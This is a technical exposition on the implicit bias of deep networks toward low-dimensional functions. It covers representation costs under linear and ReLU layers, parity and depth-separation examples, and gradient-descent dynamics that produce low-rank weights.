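Parkinson and colleagues show that the slope of f̂ never exceeds I₁(D), at any depth. This rules out a function whose singular values are small only because it is flat almost everywhere, with an arbitrarily thin spike at each training point. It also means that if the labels are not all equal, the effective index rank is at least 1 for every sufficiently small ε, where how small depends on the data. The proof bounds the sum of the squared singular values from below by a quantity proportional to I₁(D)^(−d), which can be tiny in high dimensions, so the result may not cover a practical value of ε such as 0.001.

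This argument applies even when the labels contain no pattern. For example, a training set could have 20 inputs in 20 dimensions, one unit vector along each axis, with each label, 1 or −1, chosen by a coin toss. The linear function y₁x₁ + ··· + y₂₀x₂₀, whose coefficients are the labels, fits all 20 points and has index rank 1. Two ReLU units can represent it at a cost of 2√20, or about 8.9. When L is at least 27, the lowest-cost fit therefore has effective index rank at most 1 at ε = 0.001.

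If the labels do come from a function f* of index rank r, without noise, then f* is itself an interpolant and I_r(D) ≤ R₂(f*). Setting s = r gives a corollary. The effective index rank of f̂ is at most r whenever

R₂(f*) < εr · (1 + 1/r)^(L/2)

This condition does not involve the number of samples, but it requires large depths. With R₂(f*) = 2 and ε = 0.001, it holds for L ≥ 22 when r = 1, L ≥ 35 when r = 2 and L ≥ 66 when r = 5. At L = 9, the bound for r = 1 still allows an effective index rank of 5. Parkinson and colleagues also trained networks with L ≤ 9 on synthetic data and measured low effective index ranks, which the bound therefore does not explain. With noisy labels, f* no longer interpolates the data. The general bound still holds, but I_r(D) then includes the cost of fitting the noise.

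### Three points and one direction too many

Shallow networks do not always find a single direction when one suffices, even though the main theorem shows some preference for low mixed variation already at L = 2. Parkinson and colleagues give an example with three training points in the plane. The origin has label 0, and the points p = (cos φ, sin φ) and q = (−cos φ, sin φ) have label 1. For φ = π/12, or 15 degrees, p is about (0.97, 0.26) and q is about (−0.97, 0.26).

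The function |x₁|/cos φ fits all three points and varies only along x₁. Its two units each have output weight 1/cos φ, so R₂ = 2/cos φ ≈ 2.07. The function [pᵀx]₊ + [qᵀx]₊ also fits all three points, but it has index rank 2. Each of its units points directly at a different training point and rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 instead of 0.97, so an output weight of 1 is enough and R₂ = 2.

No interpolant costs less than 2. For any unit [wᵀx + b]₊ with ‖w‖ = 1, the sum of its values at p and q minus twice its value at the origin lies between −1 and 1 when φ is below 30 degrees. For the whole interpolant, the constant c cancels and the same combination equals 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so the absolute output weights must add up to at least 2. Parkinson and colleagues refine this argument to prove that the two-direction fit is the only interpolant that attains 2. The 30-degree limit matters because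 a single unit along x₂ can also fit the data, at a cost of 1/sin φ. This cost is 3.86 at 15 degrees but drops below 2 above 30 degrees.

Adding linear layers reverses the order of the two fits' costs. A function of index rank 1 has a cost of exactly R₂^(2/L), so the one-direction fit has a cost of √2.07, or 1.44, at L = 4. If the input density is radially symmetric, the two-direction fit has singular values of about 0.88 and 0.28, and its mixed variation gives a lower bound on its cost at L = 4 of √0.88 + √0.28, or 1.47.

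At L = 3 the bounds leave the comparison open, since the one-direction fit costs 1.62 and the other costs between 1.59 and 2. We can go further by computing Φ₃, the rescaled penalty from the previous section, for a family of networks between the two. Tilt the two units away from the x₁ axis by an angle θ, so that they point along (cos θ, sin θ) and (−cos θ, sin θ). To fit the data, each needs the output weight 1/cos(φ − θ), and the penalties are

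- at L = 2: 2/cos(φ − θ)
- at L = 3: [2(cos θ + sin θ)/cos(φ − θ)]^(2/3)

Setting θ = 0 gives the one-direction fit, and setting θ = φ gives the two-direction fit. A small tilt away from zero lowers the output weights by a fraction of about 0.27θ. At L = 2 this is the only effect, so the penalty keeps falling until θ = φ. At L = 3 the tilt also raises cos θ + sin θ by a fraction of about θ, which outweighs the reduction in the output weights. Within this family, one linear layer is therefore enough to align the units exactly, with a penalty of 1.62, compared with 1.82 for the shallow fit.

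These comparisons cover particular functions, and some other interpolant could have a lower cost than all of them. The general bound covers every interpolant but is informative only at larger L. It limits the second singular value of the lowest-cost fit to 2.07 · 2^(−L/2). At L = 4 this limit is 0.52, which is above the shallow fit's 0.28. It falls to 0.26 at L = 6 and is below 0.001 from L = 23.

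### Parity, where averaging over directions is cheaper

The costs at L = 2 differ by less than 4 per cent in that example, but for the parity function the gap grows with the dimension d. Parity is the product of d coordinates, each 1 or −1, so it is 1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. The sum of the coordinates determines the number of −1s, so a sawtooth function of the sum fits all 2^d points, and parity is a single-index model on these points.

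Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford (2022), in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias*, showed that any fit along one direction has a cost of at least d^(3/2). The direction needs a non-zero component in every coordinate. Otherwise, two points that differ only in the missing coordinate would have the same projection but opposite labels. Flipping one coordinate at a time gives a path from the corner of the cube with the smallest projection to the corner with the largest. The projections increase along the path's d + 1 points while the labels alternate between 1 and −1, so the function has to zigzag d times. The projections span at most 2√d, the length of the cube's diagonal, so the average gap is at most 2/√d and a typical zigzag has a slope of √d or more. Adding up the changes of slope gives the bound.

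Functions that vary in many directions can fit the data at a lower cost. Let d be even, and choose a direction w whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. The cube's corners with wᵀx = 0 agree with w in exactly half of their coordinates, so they all have the same parity. A single narrow bump along w, positive or negative as required, fits all of them and is zero at every other corner. Its cost is 4√d. Ardeshir and colleagues average these bumps over all 2^d choices of w. Only about 0.8/√d of the bumps are non-zero at any given corner, so they multiply the average by about 1.25√d to fit the data. The total cost is then at most about 5d.

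For d = 100, the averaged fit has a cost of at most 503, while every one-direction fit has a cost of at least 1,000. The sawtooth has a cost of 1,980. Ardeshir and colleagues also proved that every fit has a cost of at least order d, so averaging is optimal up to a constant factor. Their version of R₂ leaves out the cost of linear functions, but they show that including it changes only constants. The exact construction needs exponentially many units, but a width of order d^(3/2) is enough if a small error is acceptable.

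The same pattern holds for other oscillating functions. For a cosine wave of period ρ along the cube's diagonal, with ρ between roughly 1/√d and 1, the best one-direction fit has an R₂ on the order of √d/ρ². Averaging over directions lowers this to about √d/ρ, up to logarithmic factors, so minimising R₂ favours many directions most strongly when the link function oscillates quickly.

Parkinson and colleagues use parity to separate shallow networks from networks with linear layers. In high dimensions, no lowest-cost shallow fit has index rank 1, but with enough linear layers every lowest-cost fit has effective index rank 1. By the corollary, a depth above 3 log₂ d + 2 log₂(2/ε) is enough, because the sawtooth has a cost below 2d^(3/2). For d = 100 and ε = 0.001, that means L = 42, and doubling the dimension adds only three layers.

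### When the best fit is too simple

Every dataset with distinct inputs has an interpolant of index rank 1, even if the labels come from a function that varies in many directions. Parkinson and colleagues prove this by projecting the inputs onto a line. Two inputs land on the same point only if the line is perpendicular to the difference between them. In the plane, 32 samples form 496 pairs, so at most 496 directions fail and almost every line keeps all the samples apart. A piecewise linear function of position along the line can then fit all the labels. I₁(D) is therefore always finite, and with enough linear layers the lowest-cost fit has effective index rank 1 even when the true function has a higher index rank. Parkinson and colleagues call such fits rank deficient.

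Their example uses 32 noiseless samples of f*(x) = [x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊, the two-direction function from earlier, which has R₂ = 2. They estimate that the lowest-cost one-direction interpolant, which zigzags steeply along its direction, has R₂ of about 287.5. The table compares the costs of the two functions, assuming an input density symmetric in each coordinate, which gives f* singular values of 0.87 and 0.5.

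| Depth L | True function, lower bound | True function, upper bound | One-direction fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 287.5 |
| 4 | 1.64 | 2.00 | 16.96 |
| 9 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 3.52 |
| 16 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 17 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| 18 | 1.91 | 2.00 | 1.88 |

The main theorem alone shows that the true function f* has a lower cost than the zigzag up to L = 16 and a higher cost from L = 18. The exact cost of f* is 2 at every depth, which is enough to show that the zigzag also has the lower cost at L = 17. From that depth on, f* is not the lowest-cost fit, although it generated the data, fits every sample and is far smoother than the zigzag. If the search missed a zigzag with a lower cost, the switch happens at a smaller L.

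The lowest-cost fit at L = 18 need not be this zigzag or have index rank 1. The general bound limits its second singular value to 0.56 at L = 18 and 0.40 at L = 19, compared with 0.5 for the true function. The limit does not fall below 0.001 until L = 37.

More data raise the depth at which the one-direction fit has a lower cost than f*, but slowly. If n samples are spread over the plane and projected onto a line, neighbouring projections will typically be about 1/n apart. If their labels differ by a fixed amount, the one-direction fit needs about n slopes of order n, and its cost grows roughly like n². Its cost falls below that of f* at L = 2 log₂ I₁(D), so by this rough estimate, doubling the number of samples raises that depth by about four layers. Large samples thus leave a wide range of safe depths, but the range can be narrow with a few dozen samples or a very smooth one-direction fit.

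For this reason, Parkinson and colleagues recommend tuning the number of linear layers on held-out data. They never observed a rank-deficient network in their experiments, which went up to L = 9. At that depth, the zigzag in the table still has a cost of 3.52, well above the true function's.

### Fits that only nearly minimise the cost

Training rarely finds an exact minimum, and with weight decay it does not fit the data exactly either. Parkinson and colleagues extend the bound to both cases. If an interpolant's cost exceeds the minimum by a factor of at most 1 + α, the bound on its effective index rank grows by the same factor:

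rank_{I,ε}(f̂) ≤ min over s of ⌊ (1 + α) · s · (I_s(D)/(εs))^(2/L) ⌋

The same bound on rank holds, for every λ > 0, for any function whose average squared error plus λR_L is within a factor 1 + α of the minimum. The interpolant with the smallest R_L has zero error, so its objective is λ times its R_L. The near-minimiser's objective is at most 1 + α times that amount. Since its error cannot be negative, its R_L is at most 1 + α times the smallest R_L of any interpolant. The bound therefore also applies to near-minimisers that leave some training error, for example to avoid fitting noise.

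A modest α can require many more layers. For the three-point data, an exact minimiser has effective index rank 1 at ε = 0.001 when L ≥ 23. The bound implies the same when L ≥ 26 for α = 0.1, but only when L ≥ 54 for α = 0.5.

The tolerance is also smaller for functions of higher rank. If the data come from a function of index rank 5, the bound with the term s = 5 can exclude a sixth direction only if 5(1 + α) is below 6, so α must be less than 0.2 at any depth. This is because the cost approaches the index rank at large depth, where the cost of a function with six directions is only 20 per cent higher than that of one with five.

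### Constants, rates and generalisation

A low effective index rank does not by itself make predictions accurate. With the coin-toss labels, the deep lowest-cost fit uses one direction and has no predictive value. Even when the target is a single-index model, the bound limits only the number of directions and does not guarantee that they are near the central subspace.

Linear layers could at best improve the constants in the error rate, because shallow networks already adapt to an unknown subspace. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, the preprint of the 2017 paper mentioned earlier, Bach (2014) studied shallow networks of unlimited width with an ℓ1-type penalty closely related to R₂. For n samples and d inputs, his bound on the excess error is of order n^(−1/(d+3)) log n without assumptions about structure. If the target depends only on an unknown subspace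 of dimension r, the bound is of order √d · n^(−1/(r+3)) log n, so d no longer appears in the exponent. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples when r = 1, but about 8 million times as many for an unstructured function of 20 inputs.

Although Parkinson and colleagues call the shallow rate minimax, Bach's bounds are upper bounds and may not be exactly tight. For unstructured functions, the lower bound he quotes has exponent 1/d, slightly better than the 1/(d + 3) in his upper bound. For single- and multi-index models, though, the exponent already does not depend on d at L = 2, which removes the main obstacle in high dimensions. Bach's result concerns the minimiser of a convex problem for which he found no polynomial-time algorithm, so it does not show that an ordinary shallow network reaches this rate in practice.

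Halving the constant in an error of order n^(−1/4) reduces the error as much as a sixteenfold increase in data. The constants can also depend on the dimension d through the target. Rates of this kind describe a fixed link function as n grows, but the sawtooth link function for parity becomes steeper as d increases.

Ardeshir and colleagues study training data made of n random corners of the cube, labeled with their parities. They show that if n is well below d²/√(log d), then with probability at least 1/2, every lowest-cost shallow interpolant predicts new corners hardly better than the constant 0. This is because, for so few points, some interpolant costs at most 4n√(ln d)/d, while any function that tracks parity noticeably has a cost of order d. About d samples would be enough for a method that considers only parity functions. Ardeshir and colleagues' proof that the lowest-cost shallow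 fit predicts accurately requires n to be at least of order d³, and the outputs to be clipped to the range from −1 to 1.

Linear layers do not remove this difficulty for the smallest samples. With n = d/2 random corners, the inputs are almost certainly linearly independent when d is large, so a linear function fits the labels along one direction at a cost of about 2. At every depth, the R₂ of the lowest-cost fit is at most I₁(D), which is also about 2 here, while tracking parity requires a cost of order d. A method that had to learn which coordinates enter the product could not do much better, because d/2 samples do not determine them. With between d and d² samples, the data do determine the answer and the lowest-cost shallow fit still fails, but neither paper proves whether adding linear layers would help.

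## Why the result does not carry over to networks with several ReLU layers

In most deep networks, a ReLU follows every weight matrix except the last. At L = 3, such a network computes

f(x) = aᵀ[W₂[W₁x + b₁]₊ + b₂]₊ + c

Parkinson and colleagues caution that their analysis does not easily extend to networks with several ReLU layers. When they trained some of these networks on single-index data, they saw no clear preference for functions that vary in only a few directions.

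### Where the proof breaks

The theorem for linear layers relies on the weights acting on the input only through their product W. An inner ReLU prevents this because it sets some entries of W₁x + b₁ to zero, and which ones depends on x. Close to a given input, the inner layers apply the matrix W₂D(x)W₁, where the diagonal matrix D(x) has a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. This matrix can change with x, so there is no single matrix W to penalise.

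A network with two ReLU layers can compute f(x) = |x₁| + |x₂|. Four inner units compute [x₁]₊, [−x₁]₊, [x₂]₊ and [−x₂]₊, and W₂ = (1, 1, 1, 1) adds them. The outer ReLU changes nothing, because the sum is never negative. The product W₂W₁ is (0, 0), so without the inner ReLU the network would compute a constant. With the inner ReLU, W₂D(x)W₁ takes a different value in each quadrant, such as (1, 1) where both inputs are positive and (−1, 1) where only x₂ is positive.

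Each of these four matrices has rank 1, but they point in different directions. If the inputs are independent and symmetric about zero, the average of their outer products is the identity matrix. So f has index rank 2, with the same average squared slope in every direction. The earlier proof used the formula C_f = MᵀHM, which gives the EGOP low rank whenever M has low rank. Here W₂ has rank 1, but the EGOP has rank 2. Only W₁ still limits the directions in which f can vary, because every gradient is a combination of the rows of W₁. But weight decay penalises the sum of the squared entries of W₁, which alone does not favour low rank.

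Inner ReLUs also enlarge the set of functions that a network of finite width can compute, so differences between depths no longer come from the penalty alone. A network with L = 3 can compute the pyramid [1 − |x₁| − |x₂|]₊ with four inner units and one outer unit. No finite shallow network can compute it on the whole plane, because each crease of a shallow network runs along an entire line, while the pyramid's edges stop at its corners.

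### Jacobian rank and bottleneck rank

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, worked out what weight decay favours when such networks become very deep. Let S_L(f) be the smallest sum of squared weights and biases with which a network of depth L, with a ReLU after every layer but the last, can compute f. Unlike R_L, it includes the biases and has no factor 1/L. The function may have several outputs, so its derivative at x is a Jacobian matrix Jf(x) with one row per output. Jacot uses two notions of rank:

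- The Jacobian rank of f is the largest rank of Jf(x) at any point where f is differentiable.
- The bottleneck rank of f is the smallest k for which f(x) = g(h(x)), where h maps the input to k numbers, g maps those numbers to the output, and both are continuous and piecewise linear.

The Jacobian rank is never larger than the bottleneck rank, by the chain rule. The bottleneck rank is never larger than the index rank, because a function of index rank r depends only on r projections of the input, which h can compute. But the bottleneck rank can be much smaller than the index rank. For |x₁| + |x₂|, h can compute the function's value, a single number, and g can return it unchanged, so the bottleneck rank is 1 although the index rank is 2. The same choice works for every non-constant function with a single output, so |x₁| + ··· + |x₂₀| has index rank 20 and bottleneck rank 1.

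Jacot's main theorem states that, for every piecewise linear f on a bounded domain,

Jacobian rank of f ≤ lim S_L(f)/L ≤ bottleneck rank of f

where the limit is over growing L. For the upper bound, suppose f factors through k numbers. A network can compute h in its first few layers and g in its last few, and copy the k numbers unchanged through all the layers in between. Copying takes k weights of size 1 per layer, so the total is kL plus a constant, and dividing by L leaves k in the limit. For the lower bound, fix one input x. There the network is again a product of L matrices with some rows switched off, and the Hölder argument for linear layers gives

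s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + ··· ≤ S_L(f)/L

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values of Jf(x). The argument treats each input separately, so it limits the rank of each Jacobian but not the number of directions that the Jacobians cover together.

The two bounds can differ. Let m be the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|, and let f(x) = (±m, ±m), with each output taking the sign of the corresponding input. (Jacot's printed example uses the larger of the two, which would make f jump across the axes.) At any point only one input affects the outputs, so the Jacobian rank is 1. The outputs form an X-shaped cross, and f maps each point of the cross to itself. If f passed through a single number, it would have to assign a different number to each point of the cross, continuously. This is impossible, because removing the centre splits the cross into four pieces, while removing a point from an interval leaves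 at most two. The bottleneck rank is therefore 2, and the theorem places the limit between 1 and 2, inclusive. Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank, but he could not prove even that it is always an integer.

For non-constant functions with one output, both bounds equal 1, so the limit is 1. The table compares the two architectures on |x₁| + |x₂|. With linear layers, the exact formula for perpendicular directions gives R_L = 2 · 2^(2/L). With ReLU layers, the Jacobian gives a lower bound of 2^(1/L), and the four-unit network above, extended by copying layers and with its weights balanced, gives an upper bound of 16^(1/L).

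| Depth L | Linear layers, R_L | ReLU layers, S_L/L at least | ReLU layers, S_L/L at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.17 | 1.26 | 2.52 |
| 5 | 2.64 | 1.15 | 1.74 |
| 9 | 2.33 | 1.08 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 2.03 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

The representation cost tends to 2 with linear layers, because the function uses two directions, but it tends to 1 with ReLU layers. Jacot's limit is the same however many input directions a scalar predictor uses.

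### Low dimension against regularity

Since the limit is the same for so many functions, what separates them is the next term. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, expanded the cost around infinite depth:

S_L(f) = L · R⁽⁰⁾(f) + R⁽¹⁾(f) + R⁽²⁾(f)/L + ···

Here R⁽⁰⁾ is the limit from his earlier theorem, and R⁽¹⁾ measures how irregular f is. At every point where the Jacobian of f has rank R⁽⁰⁾(f), R⁽¹⁾(f) is at least twice the logarithm of the product of the Jacobian's non-zero singular values. For a scalar function, that product is the norm of the gradient.

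A steep function of one direction can therefore have a larger S_L than a gentle function of two. The slope of 5|x₁| is 5, so its S_L/L is at least 5^(2/L), while S_L/L for |x₁| + |x₂| is at most 16^(1/L) = 4^(2/L). The function of two directions thus has the smaller value at every depth when the layers are ReLU layers. With linear layers, the corresponding value for 5|x₁| is 10^(2/L), which is smaller than the value for |x₁| + |x₂| from L = 5 onward.

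For functions with several outputs, there is a trade-off between R⁽⁰⁾ and R⁽¹⁾. Each extra dimension in the bottleneck adds about L to the representation cost, but too narrow a bottleneck makes the function steep. A network with a one-dimensional bottleneck can still fit any training set, because h can project the inputs onto a line, as before, and g can map that line to a curve through all the outputs. If the N outputs fill a k-dimensional region, the shortest such curve has a length of order N^(1 − 1/k), so g must have a slope of that order somewhere. The representation cost of the true function does not depend on N, so Jacot (2022) concludes that with enough data it is lower than that of every fit with bottleneck rank 1. For k = 2, with all constants set to one, this requires N > 2^L, so doubling N lets the condition hold for about one more layer.

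In Jacot's experiments, training often produced networks whose rank was too high, but never one that fitted the data with too low a rank. On synthetic data of true rank 2, the rank fell as the depth L increased. Over each range of depths with the same rank, the sum of squared weights grew linearly with L, with slope equal to that rank, as the expansion predicts. Beyond L = 25, training failed and the weights collapsed to zero. Jacot suggests that gradient descent avoids the low-rank fits because they are so steep that their minima are very narrow, but notes that the comparison of costs may also play a part.

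Another of his experiments has a target that the bias from linear layers would disfavour. The network had to predict the course of a small optimisation problem from its starting vector. The answer depended almost entirely on two numbers, the vector's position along a fixed axis and its distance from that axis. The distance changes in every direction perpendicular to the axis, so the target has full index rank, but its bottleneck rank is 2. After training at L = 25, the weight matrices in the middle of the network had two large singular values, and starting vectors that differed only by a rotation about the axis had almost the same hidden representation. *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024) draws the same contrast with shallow and linear networks, where the learned features depend linearly on the input and arise in the first weight matrix.

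Low-rank weight matrices are thus weak evidence that a network's function depends on few input directions. Jacot proved that when S_L is close to kL, most weight matrices are close to matrices with k singular values equal to 1 and the rest zero. For the balanced network that computes |x₁| + |x₂| at L = 100, his bound for k = 1 on the squared distance from such matrices averages 0.02 per layer. Almost every weight matrix is therefore close to a rank-1 matrix, but the function varies equally in every direction of the plane.

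In 2025, Parkinson and colleagues called the representation cost of general deep networks at finite depth a significant open problem. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) studies the function spaces that this cost defines for ReLU networks of any fixed depth, and *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) relates the cost to other norms for deep networks.

### Functions that need a second ReLU layer

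A second ReLU layer can reduce the number of samples that learning requires, by a route that has nothing to do with few directions. Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024), in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, compared ReLU networks of depth 2 and depth 3, both of unlimited width and both trained to keep the sum of squared weights small. Each input is a pair of random unit vectors u and v in d dimensions, and the target is

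f(u, v) = ψ(√d · uᵀv)

where ψ is a sawtooth with 3d cycles between −1 and 1 that is zero elsewhere. They adapted this target from a 2017 construction by Amit Daniely. Their theorem has two parts:

- At depth 2, the expected squared error stays above 0.0001 unless the number of samples is exponential in d, even if someone who knows the target picks the best trade-off between training error and cost.
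- At depth 3, a number of samples of order d¹⁵/ε² is enough for an error of ε with high probability.

The proof for depth 2 resembles the argument about parity. Any shallow network that approximates the target must have a cost exponential in d. But n samples are usually far enough apart that some shallow network can fit them all at a cost of order n^((d+3)/(d−1)), which is close to n for large d. Training that minimizes the cost will therefore fit the samples without approximating the target, unless n is exponential in d.

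At depth 3, the first ReLU layer can approximate the inner product uᵀv and the second can compute the sawtooth exactly, at a total cost of order d^(5/2). For networks of cost at most M trained on n samples, the gap between training error and true error is of order M³/√n. With M = d^(5/2), a gap of ε requires n to be of order d¹⁵/ε².

These bounds are loose, and Parkinson and colleagues state that better ones are possible in both parts. For d = 10, d¹⁵ is a thousand trillion. If the sawtooth swings over the full range from −1 to 1, the target's mean square is about 0.2, so an error of 0.0001 would be an excellent fit in most applications. The target also becomes steeper as d grows, and nobody has yet proved a separation of this kind for functions with bounded slopes.

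Any target that depth 2 learns from a number of samples polynomial in d and 1/ε can also be learned at depth 3 from polynomially many samples. If depth 2 succeeds, some shallow network of low representation cost approximates the target. Adding a layer that copies the input turns it into a depth-3 network whose representation cost is larger by at most a constant factor and a term of order d. *Depth Separation in Learning via Representation Costs* (Parkinson, 2024) sums up its two theorems by calling the functions that are easy at depth 2 a strict subset of those that are easy at depth 3, where "easy" means only that the number of samples is polynomial. The guarantee for depth 3 involves roughly the sixth power of the number of samples that suffices at depth 2, so 1,000 samples could become 10¹⁸, and a shallow network may still be the better choice for a particular problem.

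Depth allows composition here, since the second ReLU layer can act on a nonlinear quantity that the first has computed. This benefit does not depend on how many directions the target varies along. The gradient of uᵀv with respect to u is v, which can point anywhere, so the target varies equally along all 2d input directions and has the largest possible index rank, although its bottleneck rank is 1.

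Adding any number of linear layers would not make this target learnable. As before, the lowest-cost fit has an R₂ of at most I₁(D), the R₂ of the best one-direction fit. When n samples are projected onto a random line, they typically stay at least about 1/n² apart, up to a factor that depends on d, so I₁(D) grows no faster than about n³. An accurate fit needs an R₂ exponential in d, so the number of samples must again be exponential in d.

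*On the Role of Depth in Deep Learning* (2026), Parkinson's dissertation at the University of Chicago, combines the two lines of work. Its abstract, the only part that is public, describes a family of functions that are provably hard to learn without sufficient depth, a bias of deeper models towards low-dimensional structure, and an inverse problem in which deep networks adapt to such structure and become more robust to noise. The abstract attributes the bias to deeper models in general, but the theorem published in 2025 proves it only when the added layers are linear.

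## How gradient descent lowers the rank of the weights

The theorems on representation cost describe global minimisers, which training may not reach. Proofs that follow the training steps exist for simpler settings: shallow networks, purely linear networks, and deep ReLU networks at the very start of training. None of the theorems below covers training all the weights in the architecture of Parkinson and colleagues, where linear layers precede a ReLU layer.

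### Weight decay and the directions a target ignores

*Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues, 2022) studies a shallow network with standard Gaussian inputs and labels from a multi-index model, y = g(Vᵀx), possibly with noise. Training changes only the inner weight vectors w₁, ..., w_m, and the output weights a_j and biases b_j keep their initial values. With enough weight decay, the inner weights converge to the central subspace.

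The proof rests on Stein's lemma. For a standard Gaussian vector x and a sufficiently regular function h,

E[h(x)x] = E[∇h(x)]

In one dimension this is integration by parts, because the Gaussian density p satisfies p′(t) = −t·p(t). Now let σ be the activation function and z_j = w_jᵀx + b_j the input to unit j. With half the squared error as the loss, the average gradient for w_j is

E[(f(x) − y) a_j σ′(z_j) x]

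Stein's lemma replaces the factor x by a derivative of everything in front of it. The product rule then gives three terms:

- Differentiating f(x) gives a combination of the weight vectors w₁, ..., w_m.
- Differentiating σ′(z_j) gives a multiple of w_j.
- Differentiating y gives a multiple of V∇g(Vᵀx), which lies in the central subspace.

Let W_⊥ be the matrix whose rows are the parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to the central subspace. The term from y contributes nothing to it. With step size η and a penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖_F², one step of gradient descent changes W_⊥ to

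(I − η(H + λI)) W_⊥

where the m × m matrix H holds the coefficients from the other two terms. The target still affects H through the error f(x) − y, but H can only rescale and mix what W_⊥ already contains. If W_⊥ starts at zero, it stays there.

W_⊥ shrinks from any other starting point if H + λI has only positive eigenvalues and η is small enough. Differentiating f(x) contributes a positive semidefinite matrix to H, but differentiating σ′ contributes a term that can be negative, which λ must outweigh. For a ReLU, σ″ is zero except at zero, so this term depends on the probability density of z_j at zero, which a non-zero bias keeps bounded. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues assume output weights of size at most 1/m, biases of 1 or −1, and a loss with slope at most 1, such as the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Then λ = (0.97 + γ)/m is enough for any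 γ > 0, and each step multiplies the bound on the norm of W_⊥ by 1 − ηγ/m. If that factor is 0.9, the bound falls to 1 per cent of its initial value in 44 steps.

Those steps use the exact average gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with one fresh example per step adds noise in every direction, so W_⊥ does not vanish completely. After T examples, the root-mean-square length of its rows is at most of order √(d/T), regardless of the network's width.

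The alignment comes from Stein's lemma, but it also requires weight decay. Without weight decay, training never changes what the data leave undetermined, as in the earlier example with two weights. In a network of two linear units with output weights of 1, the output depends only on w₁ + w₂, so training never changes the difference w₁ − w₂, including its part outside the central subspace. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues trained 1,000 ReLU units on a single-index target with two inputs, and the weight vectors gathered along the target's direction only when they used weight decay.

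The weight decay in the theorem is large. In the ReLU setting above, the gradient of the loss for a single unit has length at most about 0.8/m, so a weight vector that decays at a rate of 0.97/m cannot settle at a length above 0.82. Too much decay causes underfitting, which can occur even when the weights converge to the central subspace, because a matrix of zeros also lies in it. Stein's lemma also requires an average over Gaussian inputs, which a small fixed dataset does not reproduce. On the three-point dataset from earlier, the lowest-cost shallow fit keeps an unnecessary second direction.

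### Rank-one updates

Another argument for low rank does not need Gaussian inputs. For a single example (x_i, y_i), the gradient of the loss with respect to the inner matrix W of a shallow ReLU network is

(f(x_i) − y_i) · (output weights of the active units) · x_iᵀ

This is a column times a row, so it has rank one. *Towards Better Generalization* (Chen, Yi and Yang, 2024) combines this fact with weight decay, which gradually erases the initial matrix and leaves W as a weighted sum of recent updates. But a sum of a thousand rank-one matrices can easily have full rank, so the argument needs a further condition.

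Chen and colleagues assume that training has made the gradient small on every batch of B examples, not just on average over the data. If the gradient, including the weight decay term μW, has norm at most ε on every batch, then W lies within 2Bε/μ of a rank-one matrix. This is because the gradients of two batches that differ in one example differ by at most 2ε, so the contributions of the two exchanged examples differ by at most 2Bε. All examples therefore contribute nearly the same rank-one matrix, which μW must nearly cancel.

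The condition is very restrictive, because every row of the matrix that example i contributes is a multiple of x_iᵀ, and this matrix has to be nearly the same for all i. If ε = 0 and W is not zero, all the training inputs must be parallel. If two training inputs are perpendicular, the same argument limits the norm of W to √2 · 2Bε/μ, so the theorem's error margin is about as large as W. We therefore learn little from the theorem about networks that fit data spread over many directions. Chen and colleagues' experiments on regression and classification, in which low rank appeared only with weight decay, are more informative than the bound.

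### Small initial weights and modes that grow in turn

Small initial weights can produce low rank without any weight decay, at least for a time. The simplest example is a two-layer linear network, W₂W₁x. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, the target is a linear map with singular values 4 and 1, and the initial weights line up with its singular vectors. Each singular value s, or mode, then has its own pair of weights, a in W₁ and b in W₂, and its own error ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent with very small steps follows

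da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab satisfies

du/dt = 2u(s − u), with solution u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

u grows exponentially at rate 2s while it is small, then levels off at s. It reaches half its final value at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s).

| Initial value u₀ | Strength 4, half learned at | Strength 1, half learned at | Ratio |
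|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.04 | 3.45 | 3.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.90 | 6.91 | 3.6 |
| 10⁻¹² | 3.63 | 13.82 | 3.8 |

The two-layer network learns the stronger mode about four times sooner than the weaker one, and the ratio approaches 4 as the initial weights shrink. In a linear network with one layer, each mode follows s(1 − e^(−t)) when it starts at zero, so both are half learned at t = 0.69. The factorisation delays learning in the two-layer network because the gradient for each weight contains the other weight as a factor, and both weights are tiny at first.

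For u₀ = 10⁻⁶, the strong mode reaches 99 per cent of its final value at t = 2.5, but the weak mode doesn't reach 1 per cent until t = 4.6. Between these times, the product W₂W₁ is almost a rank-one matrix, and the error, which started at 8.5, stays close to 0.5. The network is then near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill. Both derivatives for the weak mode are zero at a = b = 0, yet increasing a and b together lowers the error. The origin, where neither mode is present, is also a saddle. With more modes, training passes near a sequence of saddles, and the rank rises by one after each. The rank stops rising early only if a low-rank matrix already fits the data.

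In this example the low rank is temporary, because the weak mode eventually reaches its full value. Weight decay can make it permanent. Adding (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the error changes the equation to

du/dt = 2u(s − λ − u)

Modes stronger than λ now level off at s − λ, and weaker ones shrink to zero. Minimising ½(s − u)² + λu, where λu is the nuclear-norm penalty from earlier, gives the same result. So in this linear example, gradient descent from small weights reaches the minimum of the penalised error.

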